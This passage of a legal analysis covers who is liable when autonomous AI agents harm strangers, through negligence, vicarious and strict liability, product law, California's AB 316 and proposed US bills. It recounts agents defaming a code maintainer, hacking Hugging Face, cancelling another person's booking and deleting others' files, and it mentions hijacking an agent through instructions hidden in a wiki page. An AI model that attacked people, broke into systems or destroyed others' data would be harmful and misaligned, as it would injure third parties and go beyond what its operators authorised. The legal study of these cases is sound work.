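The group still needed an equivalent of the employee's misconduct. It discussed this at length without reaching a final conclusion, but it preferred to compare the machine with a human helper until machines become better than people at avoiding harm, and with other technology on the market after that. If the robot's cut is twice as long as a surgeon's would have been, the misconduct is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

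Comparing the agent to a human assistant works well for the gym booking, since an assistant who cancelled a stranger's place would plainly have misbehaved, but it works badly for a price monitor that overloads a server, because no human could send requests at that rate. Bertolini and Episcopo criticise the expert group for covering too diverse a range of applications in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and the difficulty of finding one benchmark for robots and web agents supports their criticism.

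Treating agents like employees would also carry over national differences in employer liability. According to the Expert Group, a German employer can escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the helper with due care. Austrian law is narrower still, holding employers liable only for helpers who were unfit for the work or whom they knew to be dangerous. If each country applied its existing rule to machines, an operator who carefully chose a reputable agent might owe damages in one country but not in another.

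Lior favours a broader rule, strict liability for AI accidents, on different grounds. She compares an AI agent to a "judgment-proof" employee, one with no money to satisfy a court's judgment. Victims of such an employee turn to the employer, and she argues that victims of an AI agent should turn to the human behind it. That person can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the agent, while the victim can do little. Her policy case is persuasive, but the comparison is incomplete because present law does not treat an AI agent as capable of committing a tort, as even a penniless employee is.

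In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) proposes that courts treat machines as wrongdoers for the limited purpose of vicarious liability, by interpreting their behaviour as if they had intentions. The person or company deploying a machine would then be liable for tortious harm that it caused "in the course of deployment". The machine would be a new kind of legal agent but not a legal person. Without some such change, he argues, harm from a machine's unpredictable behaviour would resemble harm from a natural event, and blameless victims would bear the loss. He rejects the strict liability that applies to explosives and wild animals, since some machines will be safer than the people they replace. His theory concerns machines with physical bodies, so it would need to be adapted somewhat for an agent that only posts or edits.

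O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal, which is to impose legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law came to impose them on corporations. An agent with duties could breach them, and the breach would be the wrong that is otherwise missing. They acknowledge that this would be a significant change. It would also leave open who pays, unless another rule made someone with money liable for the agent's breach.

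Diamantis (2020) would make a corporation liable for an algorithm that it controls and from which it claims a benefit. He argues that liability would be unfair if the company never claimed to benefit, and would achieve little if it lacked enough control to fix the algorithm. OpenAI would meet both conditions for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since it ran them for its own research and could stop them. The theory covers only corporations, so it does not apply to an anonymous hobbyist, however much harm the hobbyist's agent does. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) tests possible models of liability against criteria that include good outcomes for victims and realistic prospects of adoption. Most available models fail, though Diamantis remains optimistic about finding a better one.

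Roman law treated slaves as property but made their masters answer for some of what the slaves did. The Expert Group mentions this in a footnote as possible support for its analogy. *Operational Agency* cites the rules on trade, under which a master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it, while one who had only given the slave a fund to manage was liable up to the fund's value. The paper concludes from this that a legal system can assign liability without granting personhood. It proposes that courts examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safety features for evidence of fault by the people behind it. Lior rejects the comparisons to slaves, products and animals. She argues that each ends up making a human liable for something under that human's control, as agency law already does.

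A court that accepted any of these analogies would still have to decide who the employer is. The developer may control an agent's behaviour more closely than the operator does, through training and updates. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for what she calls shadow principals, though she would adapt the law rather than abandon it. In a related proposal on strict liability, the Expert Group distinguished the person who decides when to use a technology from the company that continuously runs and updates it, and placed liability on whichever had more control over the risk. That seems sensible, but an injured third party may have to sue both to find out which is liable.

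### Agency law as a list of problems

Some scholars think agency law is more useful for designing agents than for deciding who pays. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying it directly to software. They use it to identify harms to avoid, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for technical ways to prevent them. Their confidence rests largely on APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. A shop's API can refuse an order whatever the customer's agent attempts, and they think such barriers may be stronger than any legal constraint on a human agent.

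The gym's booking software had no such barrier when Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty that a legal agent owes to the person it acts for. But Bird's agent had already put its user first, so more loyalty would not help the stranger unless training also limited what an agent may do to other people.

Kolt also uses agency law to identify problems. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Employers face the same problems with staff, and they respond with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work on AI agents. If he is right, the argument from control loses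 some of its force, because an operator facing liability cannot use them to make an agent more careful, as an employer can with staff. The argument still has some force because the operator can narrow the agent's permissions or stop using it.

Gabison and Xian also doubt that current AI agents can give the consent that an agency relationship requires. They note that many scholars therefore prefer to treat AI failures as product defects for which the provider is liable. For much of their own analysis, they assume that the user has enough control for vicarious liability to apply. They also discuss claims for careless selection or supervision of an agent, which don't depend on the agent having committed a wrong because they concern the operator's own fault.

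### Objective standards for agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from a different gap. In many areas of law, liability depends on what someone intended or knew. If a program has no intentions, people might escape liability by having programs act for them.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. For instance, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe the same high standard of care as one that employs people to do it.

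There is a good explanation for why the law is sometimes more lenient with humans than with programs. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The courts accept that some false statements will go unpunished, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying true and valuable things. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

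Someone who uses an agent to publish their own opinions has a speaker's interest in what it publishes, and might stop if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin partly address this concern by applying the ordinary rules of defamation, with some adjustments, to a person who prompts a model and then publishes its output. They say little about a person who lets an agent publish text they haven't read.

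Ayres and Balkin also leave unclear whose conduct a court should measure. A careful operator would be liable for an agent's bad behaviour, as an employer would be for an employee's, if the court asks whether the agent behaved as a reasonable person would, but not if it asks whether the operator took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin use both kinds of language, though their discussion of defamation focuses more on the care taken by designers and users, which is ordinary negligence.

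### A bug-fixing agent publishes a defamatory post

Suppose an operator tells an agent to fix bugs in open-source software, blog about its work and answer comments by itself. A maintainer rejects its code, and the agent publishes false and damaging statements about him. These facts resemble the MJ Rathbun case, though no court has ruled on whether the post about Shambaugh was defamatory.

If a junior programmer employed by a company had done this, the company would probably be liable. Blogging was part of the job, the post concerned the job, and putting pressure on a maintainer was a misguided way of getting the code accepted. The company would probably not be liable if the programmer had used the blog to attack a former landlord. Even a quarrel that starts at work can become a frolic once the employee is acting purely from spite. The equivalent for an agent is hard to identify, because an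 agent has no life outside its task.

The operator would probably argue that nobody asked for an attack. That argument is weaker if the operator told the agent to answer comments without checking first, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. An employer who leaves the response to an employee's judgement has made exercising that judgement part of the job, even when the employee does it badly. The instruction may have implied limits, as Kolt's example suggests, and any sensible employee would know not to libel people. But like the ban on speeding, those limits concern what the employee was allowed to do, and breaking them doesn't take the act outside the job.

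In an American court, a jury would usually decide whether the act was within the scope of the work. It would want to see the instructions, the personality file, the messages and any written reasoning by the agent, and the operator may hold nearly all of this evidence. The Expert Group proposed a presumption against any party that fails to keep logs or refuses reasonable access to them. The operator could then try to disprove whatever the missing records would have shown. Without such a rule, an operator could benefit from giving vague instructions and keeping poor records.

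This assumes that the court accepts the comparison with an employee. On DeMott's view the court would reject it, and the maintainer would have to prove that the operator was careless. Ayres and Balkin would expect a user to take care in writing the prompt and in deciding whether to publish, since current models are known to make things up. An operator who gave the agent a combative personality file and let it publish posts that the operator hadn't read would have trouble meeting that standard.

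The careless operator may well lose under either approach, so the choice matters most for a careful one. Such an operator might test the agent, give it moderate instructions and review every post, yet still miss one false sentence that no reasonable reviewer would have caught. The operator would have to pay if the agent's conduct counted as an employee's wrong, but the maintainer would probably have no claim against the operator if the agent were merely an instrument. The argument for making the operator pay is that it benefits from the agent's work and can spread the loss, and that argument is much stronger for a company with insurance than for a volunteer who was trying to help a software project.

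### What California's AB 316 changes

California has barred the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because the AI acted on its own. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers operators as well as developers.

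Few defendants seem to have argued that their AI acted autonomously and that they are therefore not liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, found no example of this defence succeeding. The best-known attempt came after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. However, Moffatt was a customer relying on the airline's own website, and a stranger harmed by someone's agent would have a harder case.

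AB 316 does not make an operator liable for an agent as an employer is for an employee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that the bill neither changes the basis of liability nor imposes strict liability. A claimant in negligence must still prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, more accurately called it a small step.

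Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. For example, Bird could still blame the gym's booking software, and an operator could blame the developer.

The foreseeability provision may matter most. An early committee analysis predicted that defendants would argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and said the bill was meant to foreclose that argument. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text protects all three kinds of evidence.

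Judges will therefore have to separate two similar-sounding arguments. An operator may argue that no reasonable person would have expected a bug-fixing agent to attack a maintainer, but may not escape liability merely by saying that the agent published the post on its own. If a California court ever treated an agent like an employee, the operator might also argue that the agent was on a frolic of its own, which would be hard to distinguish from the defence that the legislature has abolished.

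## Legal analysis: the operator's own fault, and liability without fault

If courts will not treat an agent like an employee, an injured third party must either prove that the operator was careless or rely on a rule that imposes liability without fault. Negligence law covers every kind of operator, but the injured person has to prove fault without having seen how the operator set up the agent. Rules that don't require fault exist for animals, explosives and defective products, but lawyers disagree about how well any of them fits software.

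### Negligence when the agent had a free hand

Suppose a retired teacher installs a free AI agent on her laptop, gives it her passwords and lets it run any command without asking. She tells it to tidy up a local-history wiki she helps edit, and goes to bed. By morning it has deleted several hundred photographs other people had uploaded, and nobody has copies of some of them.

In England, the best guide to her position is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It isn't law, but a court would probably take it seriously, because English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*). The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", which includes the teacher's agent. It sees "no conceptual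 reason" why negligence should not apply when AI fails (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

The contributors can make a fair case that the operator owed them a duty of care. She sent the agent into pages full of other people's work, so her choice would closely affect people like them. The type of loss is a bigger problem for them. A court can apply ordinary negligence if it regards the deleted files as damaged property, but it may refuse the claim as pure economic loss if it sees only lost sales of prints.

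They would have more trouble if a vandal had hijacked the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a wiki page. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that people who develop or deploy AI are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of it unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's uses, the more extreme the circumstances must be for them to be liable. This view is lenient toward someone who gives an all-purpose agent all her passwords. But her agent read strangers' text and could delete strangers' files, and a court could reasonably find that she should have seen the danger in combining the two.

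When deciding breach, a court should consider permissions and supervision together, because tighter permissions can make up for less supervision, and closer supervision for broader permissions. An operator can't reasonably be expected to watch a laptop all night, but one who plans to be asleep has more reason to withhold the power to delete, or to make the agent list its proposed deletions and wait for approval. Either precaution would have taken her a few minutes.

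The taskforce is firmest on foreseeability. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that AI causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision the developer or deployer exercised or should have exercised.

The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it happens need not be. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and suffered burns in an explosion. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a lamp were predictable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. Likewise, the teacher need not have guessed that her agent would mistake the photographs for duplicates, because she could have predicted that an agent with permission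 to delete things might delete the wrong ones.

Odder behaviour is harder to judge. Abungu (2026) observes that the unpredictability that helps AI systems find novel solutions may also lead them to cause harm in ways nobody explicitly foresaw. If the agent had written to a contributor's employer and accused him of stealing pictures, the teacher could plausibly have said in 2025 that nobody would expect it. That has been harder to say since the MJ Rathbun case. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju, interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argued similarly that only the first AI company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know this might happen. That argument may not hold for private operators, who don't follow the industry's news. Still, negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have known, so the teacher's own ignorance would not by itself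 defeat a claim.

The particular lapse must have caused the harm. Poor monitoring, for example, could not have caused the gym customer's loss, because a single request did the damage. The teacher might argue that she would have approved the whole list of deletions without reading it, so an approval step would have changed nothing. That argument shouldn't help her, because reading the list is part of the care she owed.

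The taskforce accepts that AI's opacity may make causation hard to prove, but thinks the difficulties are no worse than in other fields. Victims can sometimes prove fault without knowing what happened inside the machine. Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might draw the same inference if several hundred photographs went missing after an agent was asked to tidy up.

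A victim who can't tell which of several agents did the damage is worse off. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers one existing doctrine for such cases, market-share liability. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug and nobody could tell whose pills had caused the harm, so each company could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. This worked because the pills were identical. The doctrine fits poorly when ten operators have given ten agents different instructions, and a careful operator could fairly object to paying for the others.

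### Where the English statement goes beyond carelessness

The taskforce rules out vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts, because a person can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. Vicarious liability can still arise when a human misuses the system. If the teacher had worked for a museum and run the agent carelessly as part of her job, the museum could be vicariously liable for her carelessness.

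The final version of the statement also covers non-delegable duties, which the draft had left out. A person who owes such a duty may get someone else to do the work but remains responsible for the result. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If AI causes the harm that the duty was meant to prevent, the employer or hospital is likely to be liable even if it used AI carefully. Existing law might therefore give an English patient much the same result as the EU's Expert Group wanted in its example of a surgical robot that harms someone when the hospital is not at fault. But patients and employees already have a relationship with the defendant, and the wiki's contributors have none with the teacher, so the doctrine will rarely help strangers like them.

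The taskforce's biggest change from its draft was its approach to defamation. In the draft, it asked whether the person behind an AI was a primary publisher, who creates a statement, or a secondary one, who only spreads it and has more protection. In the final version, it asks whether the person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone is more likely to count as a publisher if they review the AI's output before it appears, or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

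This could discourage a precaution that negligence law rewards, because an operator who reads every post before it goes out is more clearly a publisher than one who never looks. MJ Rathbun's operator read nothing beforehand and was apparently not running a business, so neither factor applies. But the operator had told the agent to blog frequently, which looks a lot like authorising whatever it wrote. It would be strange if an operator could avoid responsibility for an attack by taking no interest in it. Since the answer depends heavily on the facts, the taskforce's wording leaves a court free to hold such an operator responsible.

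### Reasonable care before there is a custom

English courts do not always lower the standard of care for beginners. In Nettleship v Weston (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver. In Wells v Cooper (1958), the same court required only the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter from a householder who had fitted a door handle that later came off in a visitor's hand. A private person who runs an agent on their own files is rather like the householder. Sending the agent to edit other people's work is closer to driving on a public road, and the case for holding every operator to the same standard, whatever their experience, is stronger there.

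The teacher cannot test a language model or find out why it fails. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. She can still limit what the agent is able to do, and that is much of the answer. She can give it an account that can edit but not delete, try it on one page first, check the results in the morning, and respond to complaints. A company that runs a thousand agents should do much more, including testing them before release and having someone on call who can stop them.

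Courts usually look to common practice to decide what is reasonable, and little common practice exists yet. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants face a higher bar while norms of AI safety are still emerging. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

A common practice, where one exists, does not settle the matter either. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A court might reject an operator's defense that nobody else limits what their agents can delete for the same reason.

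Until a custom develops, courts will have to rely on official warnings, professional guidance and software settings. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from bodies such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors to shape how courts judge professionals. Hobbyists have no such body, so default settings may matter more for them. If an agent asks for approval by default, an operator who turned that off made a choice that a court can examine. If the agent never asks, the operator used it as supplied, and more of the blame belongs with the developer. A&O Shearman lists record-keeping, due diligence and human oversight as practical safeguards in disputes over AI. For a private person, that might mean keeping the agent's instructions and logs.

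Using an agent is not careless in itself. The taskforce even warns that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

Pearson (2026), by contrast, argues that the law should shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are hard to understand, unpredictable and changing rapidly. Such a shield would give ordinary users certainty and spare them the cost of defending weak claims. But an operator who could not have foreseen the harm, or who took reasonable care, already has a defence. Users who ignored a risk they could have foreseen would gain most from the shield, and their victims would have to pursue a developer who may have done nothing wrong.

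### When the victim was careless too

Under English law, a court can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm. Lawyers call this contributory negligence, and the taskforce sees no reason it should not apply to AI. Pinsent Masons stresses that it cannot eliminate liability. If the teacher's agent cost a photographer £2,000 and the court put a quarter of the blame on him for keeping no copies, she would owe £1,500. A few American states, including Maryland, still bar a negligence claim if the claimant was even slightly to blame.

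The taskforce's examples mostly concern people who used the AI themselves, such as a user who ignores a system's warnings or a driver who follows its route into an obvious hazard. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats voluntary reliance on an agent separately from liability to outsiders. The photographer is an outsider. Unlike the driver, who accepted the route, he never chose to deal with the teacher's agent, so a court should be slower to blame him for failing to protect himself from it.

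How much a host's poor security helps the operator depends on who is suing. Suppose the wiki let any account delete hundreds of files with no delay and no backup. If the wiki's owner sues the teacher for the cost of restoring them, the wiki's carelessness can reduce the award. It doesn't reduce what the photographer can recover, because he wasn't at fault for it. He may also have a claim against the wiki, and whichever of the teacher and the wiki pays him can ask the other for a fair contribution. Similarly, the missing check in the gym's booking software would not reduce any claim the customer had against Bird, but Bird might be able to seek a contribution from whoever was responsible for the missing check.

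Courts will probably blame hosts more as warnings accumulate, and the Australian Signals Directorate has already told hosts to expect agents that find weaknesses quickly. But that blame should have a limit. A company that sells booking software can reasonably pay for a security review, while a volunteer who runs a village wiki probably can't. And if the law made hosts bear most of the loss, they would be paying for harm caused by agents they never invited.

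The owner of another agent could face a similar argument. Suppose an operator's agent persuades the owner's agent to pay twice for the same goods. The operator will argue that the owner's agent was absurdly easy to mislead. But if that agent is not a person, its gullibility cannot count as fault or be attributed to its owner. The court has to ask whether the owner was careless, for example by letting the agent make payments without a limit or by ignoring earlier mistakes. The rule that spares a careful operator from paying for an agent's errors therefore also protects a careful owner whose agent is fooled.

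### Animals and explosives

Animal owners, like operators of autonomous agents, benefit from something that acts on its own and cannot be sued, and the common law worked out their liability long before computers. According to Solicitors Journal, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if they were at fault or knew of its dangerous tendencies, while the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable for bringing an unpredictable risk into the community. Some commentators would treat a predictable, low-risk AI tool like a dog and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions more like a tiger.

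Someone who knows that their dog bites may have to pay for the next bite, however carefully they held the lead. Applying this rule on known tendencies to agents has some appeal, because it would make MJ Rathbun's operator liable for any further attacks after the first complaints, with no need to argue about reasonable care. But courts would often struggle to decide whether the agent that misbehaved in March was the same one running in June, because developers replace their models every few months and an operator can change an agent's character by editing a text file.

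Straying livestock are a closer match for agents in shared spaces. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a farmer whose cattle wander onto someone else's land must pay for the damage they do to the land or to property on it, even if the farmer was careful. The landowner is not at fault merely for failing to fence the cattle out, unless they had a duty to do so. Cattle are known to wander if nobody stops them, and the farmer is usually best placed to keep them in. Much of this is also true of the teacher's agent.

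A similar rule for agents would make operators repair what their agents break on other people's sites, without expecting every host to secure its site against them. It would be harder to apply, though, because a wiki invites strangers to make changes, and telling a permitted edit from a forbidden one is harder than seeing whether an animal has crossed a hedge. The livestock rule also covers only property and certain expenses, so an equivalent for agents would not cover the loss of a reputation or a place in a queue.

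Noema published an argument for treating the development of the most capable AI models like housing wild animals or blasting dynamite. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use. Running an ordinary agent probably doesn't meet either condition, because most of the harm is not physical and many people run agents. Building the most capable models is more likely to meet the test.

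Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability even on AI developers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI, wants state legislatures to impose strict liability on frontier developers. It argues that victims can't prove fault when the relevant design and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The argument about evidence is persuasive for a victim of OpenAI's test agents, who would otherwise need to understand OpenAI's training methods and monitoring. It is weaker against the teacher, because her instructions and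 settings would fit on a page or two and a court can order her to produce them.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed strict liability for both the developers of agents and the people who deploy them when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. He made the proposal at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. It would apply if an agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died or was seriously injured as a result, but not to any of the main incidents from 2026, because none of them physically injured anyone. Ohm also proposed a right to sue over damages and losses from agents' cyberattacks, which would be more useful to a company in Hugging Face's position.

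In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, published a discussion paper that considered strict liability as one option for AI agents. The paper brought together views from officials, academics, lawyers and industry. According to Solicitors Journal, it found that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases but needed some adaptation, and it reached no firm conclusions. Its discussion of strict liability drew on Rylands v Fletcher, a nineteenth-century English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for an unusual purpose may be liable without fault if it escapes and does damage. Even though OpenAI's agents escaped in the ordinary sense, the rule protects interests in land, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a server.

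Supporters say strict liability compensates victims and gives everyone certainty. Critics say it could deter people from using agents and that it treats careful and careless operators alike. The worry about deterrence is reasonable, particularly for volunteers without insurance. The complaint about equal treatment is weaker than it sounds, since careful operators should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often.

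### Defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that strict liability covers software, including AI systems, whether sold alone or inside a device. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. In some cases, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, or can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

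The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. Lost income is recoverable if it results from one of these kinds of damage, but pure economic loss on its own is not.

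These limits exclude most of the known harm that agents have done to strangers. The gym customer, who lost a place in a queue, and Hugging Face, which is a company, would have no claim. Shambaugh would have one only if the attack had caused him a medically recognised illness. The wiki's contributors have a stronger claim, because the agent destroyed their amateur photographs, which are private data.

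Even so, their claim would be against the agent's maker, not the teacher. The directive places liability on manufacturers, including component makers, and on importers and certain others in the supply chain when the manufacturer is outside the EU or can't be found. The reasoning is that a product's safety depends mainly on those who design it and profit from selling it. Someone who only uses a product is not responsible for its defects. An operator can become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then supplying it to others, but writing instructions for an agent at home would not normally qualify.

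A company that gives away an agent to win customers can still be liable for its defects, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the teacher's agent, the contributors might have no claim against them. A company that commercially supplied a defective underlying model could still be liable.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to bring, including claims against people who use AI systems, but later withdrew it. A European who wants compensation from an operator must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country.

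American product liability proposals have a similar emphasis. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Under either approach, an operator who doesn't modify the software but gives it reckless instructions might escape product liability, though not necessarily liability for negligence.

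### Hacking without a hacker: proposals in Congress

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorised access to a computer. That is difficult to prove if nobody told the agent to break in. At the Senate hearing, Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a criminal indictment. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is fair for criminal law, but too sweeping if it includes negligence.

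On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026) reported from Taiwan, in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, that the bill would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, with a different test for each.

An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so this presumably means an operator that knew of a serious risk and ran the agent anyway. That reading fits Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.

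The bill would therefore hold developers to a stricter standard than operators. Carelessness alone could make a developer liable, but not an operator who never thought about the risk. Bird would probably not have been liable when his agent first cancelled a stranger's place, since he had no idea that it would. He might have been liable if he had then sent it back to try again. The sensible reason for the difference is that developers test what their models can do and most operators can't. But "should have known" is a low threshold for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

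Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not expect charges under the present law. He also told Johnson that changing it might not help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Other objections are political. Several Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China, and Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating.

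The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. On 29 September, the heads of several AI companies signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

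This approach relies on the courts to do what regulators otherwise would, so it works only if victims can win in court. Ohm gave some reason to think they can when he told senators that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, but he still wanted Congress to add strict liability. Bessent's remark also concerns only creators, and it leaves open what happens when a sound product does harm because of how somebody used it.

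Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had only announced plans to introduce it. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a competing discussion draft on 7 October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would go further than the senators' bill, under which developers can avoid liability by taking reasonable precautions. The CLAIM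 Act would give victims of a badly behaved agent a defendant with money, but because it is aimed at developers, victims who wanted to hold the operator responsible would probably still have to prove negligence under state law.

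## Court cases on programs that enter other people's systems

When someone's agent gets into a host's computers, the host may not need to prove negligence, because it can sue under a hacking statute or for trespass to its equipment. American courts have been hearing such cases about automated programs for more than thirty years. One defendant argued that his program had gone further than he meant, and another argued that the site's users had agreed to let its program in.

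### A program that spread faster than its author meant

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. He wanted to show how weak network security was. He designed the worm to escape notice and use little of each machine's time, so it checked each computer for an existing copy. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines always report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. The worm checked machines far more often than he expected, and the copies piled up and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged. Cleaning up cost each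 site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) then punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the access, and rejected his argument that they also had to prove he intended the damage. The court also rejected his argument that he had merely gone too far on a network he was allowed to use, because his worm had exploited flaws in ordinary mail and directory programs and guessed passwords to get into machines where he had no account. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

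Congress has since divided the offence into grades, with heavier penalties for people who cause damage deliberately or recklessly. For the lowest grade, as in Morris's case, the entry must still be intentional but the damage need not be.

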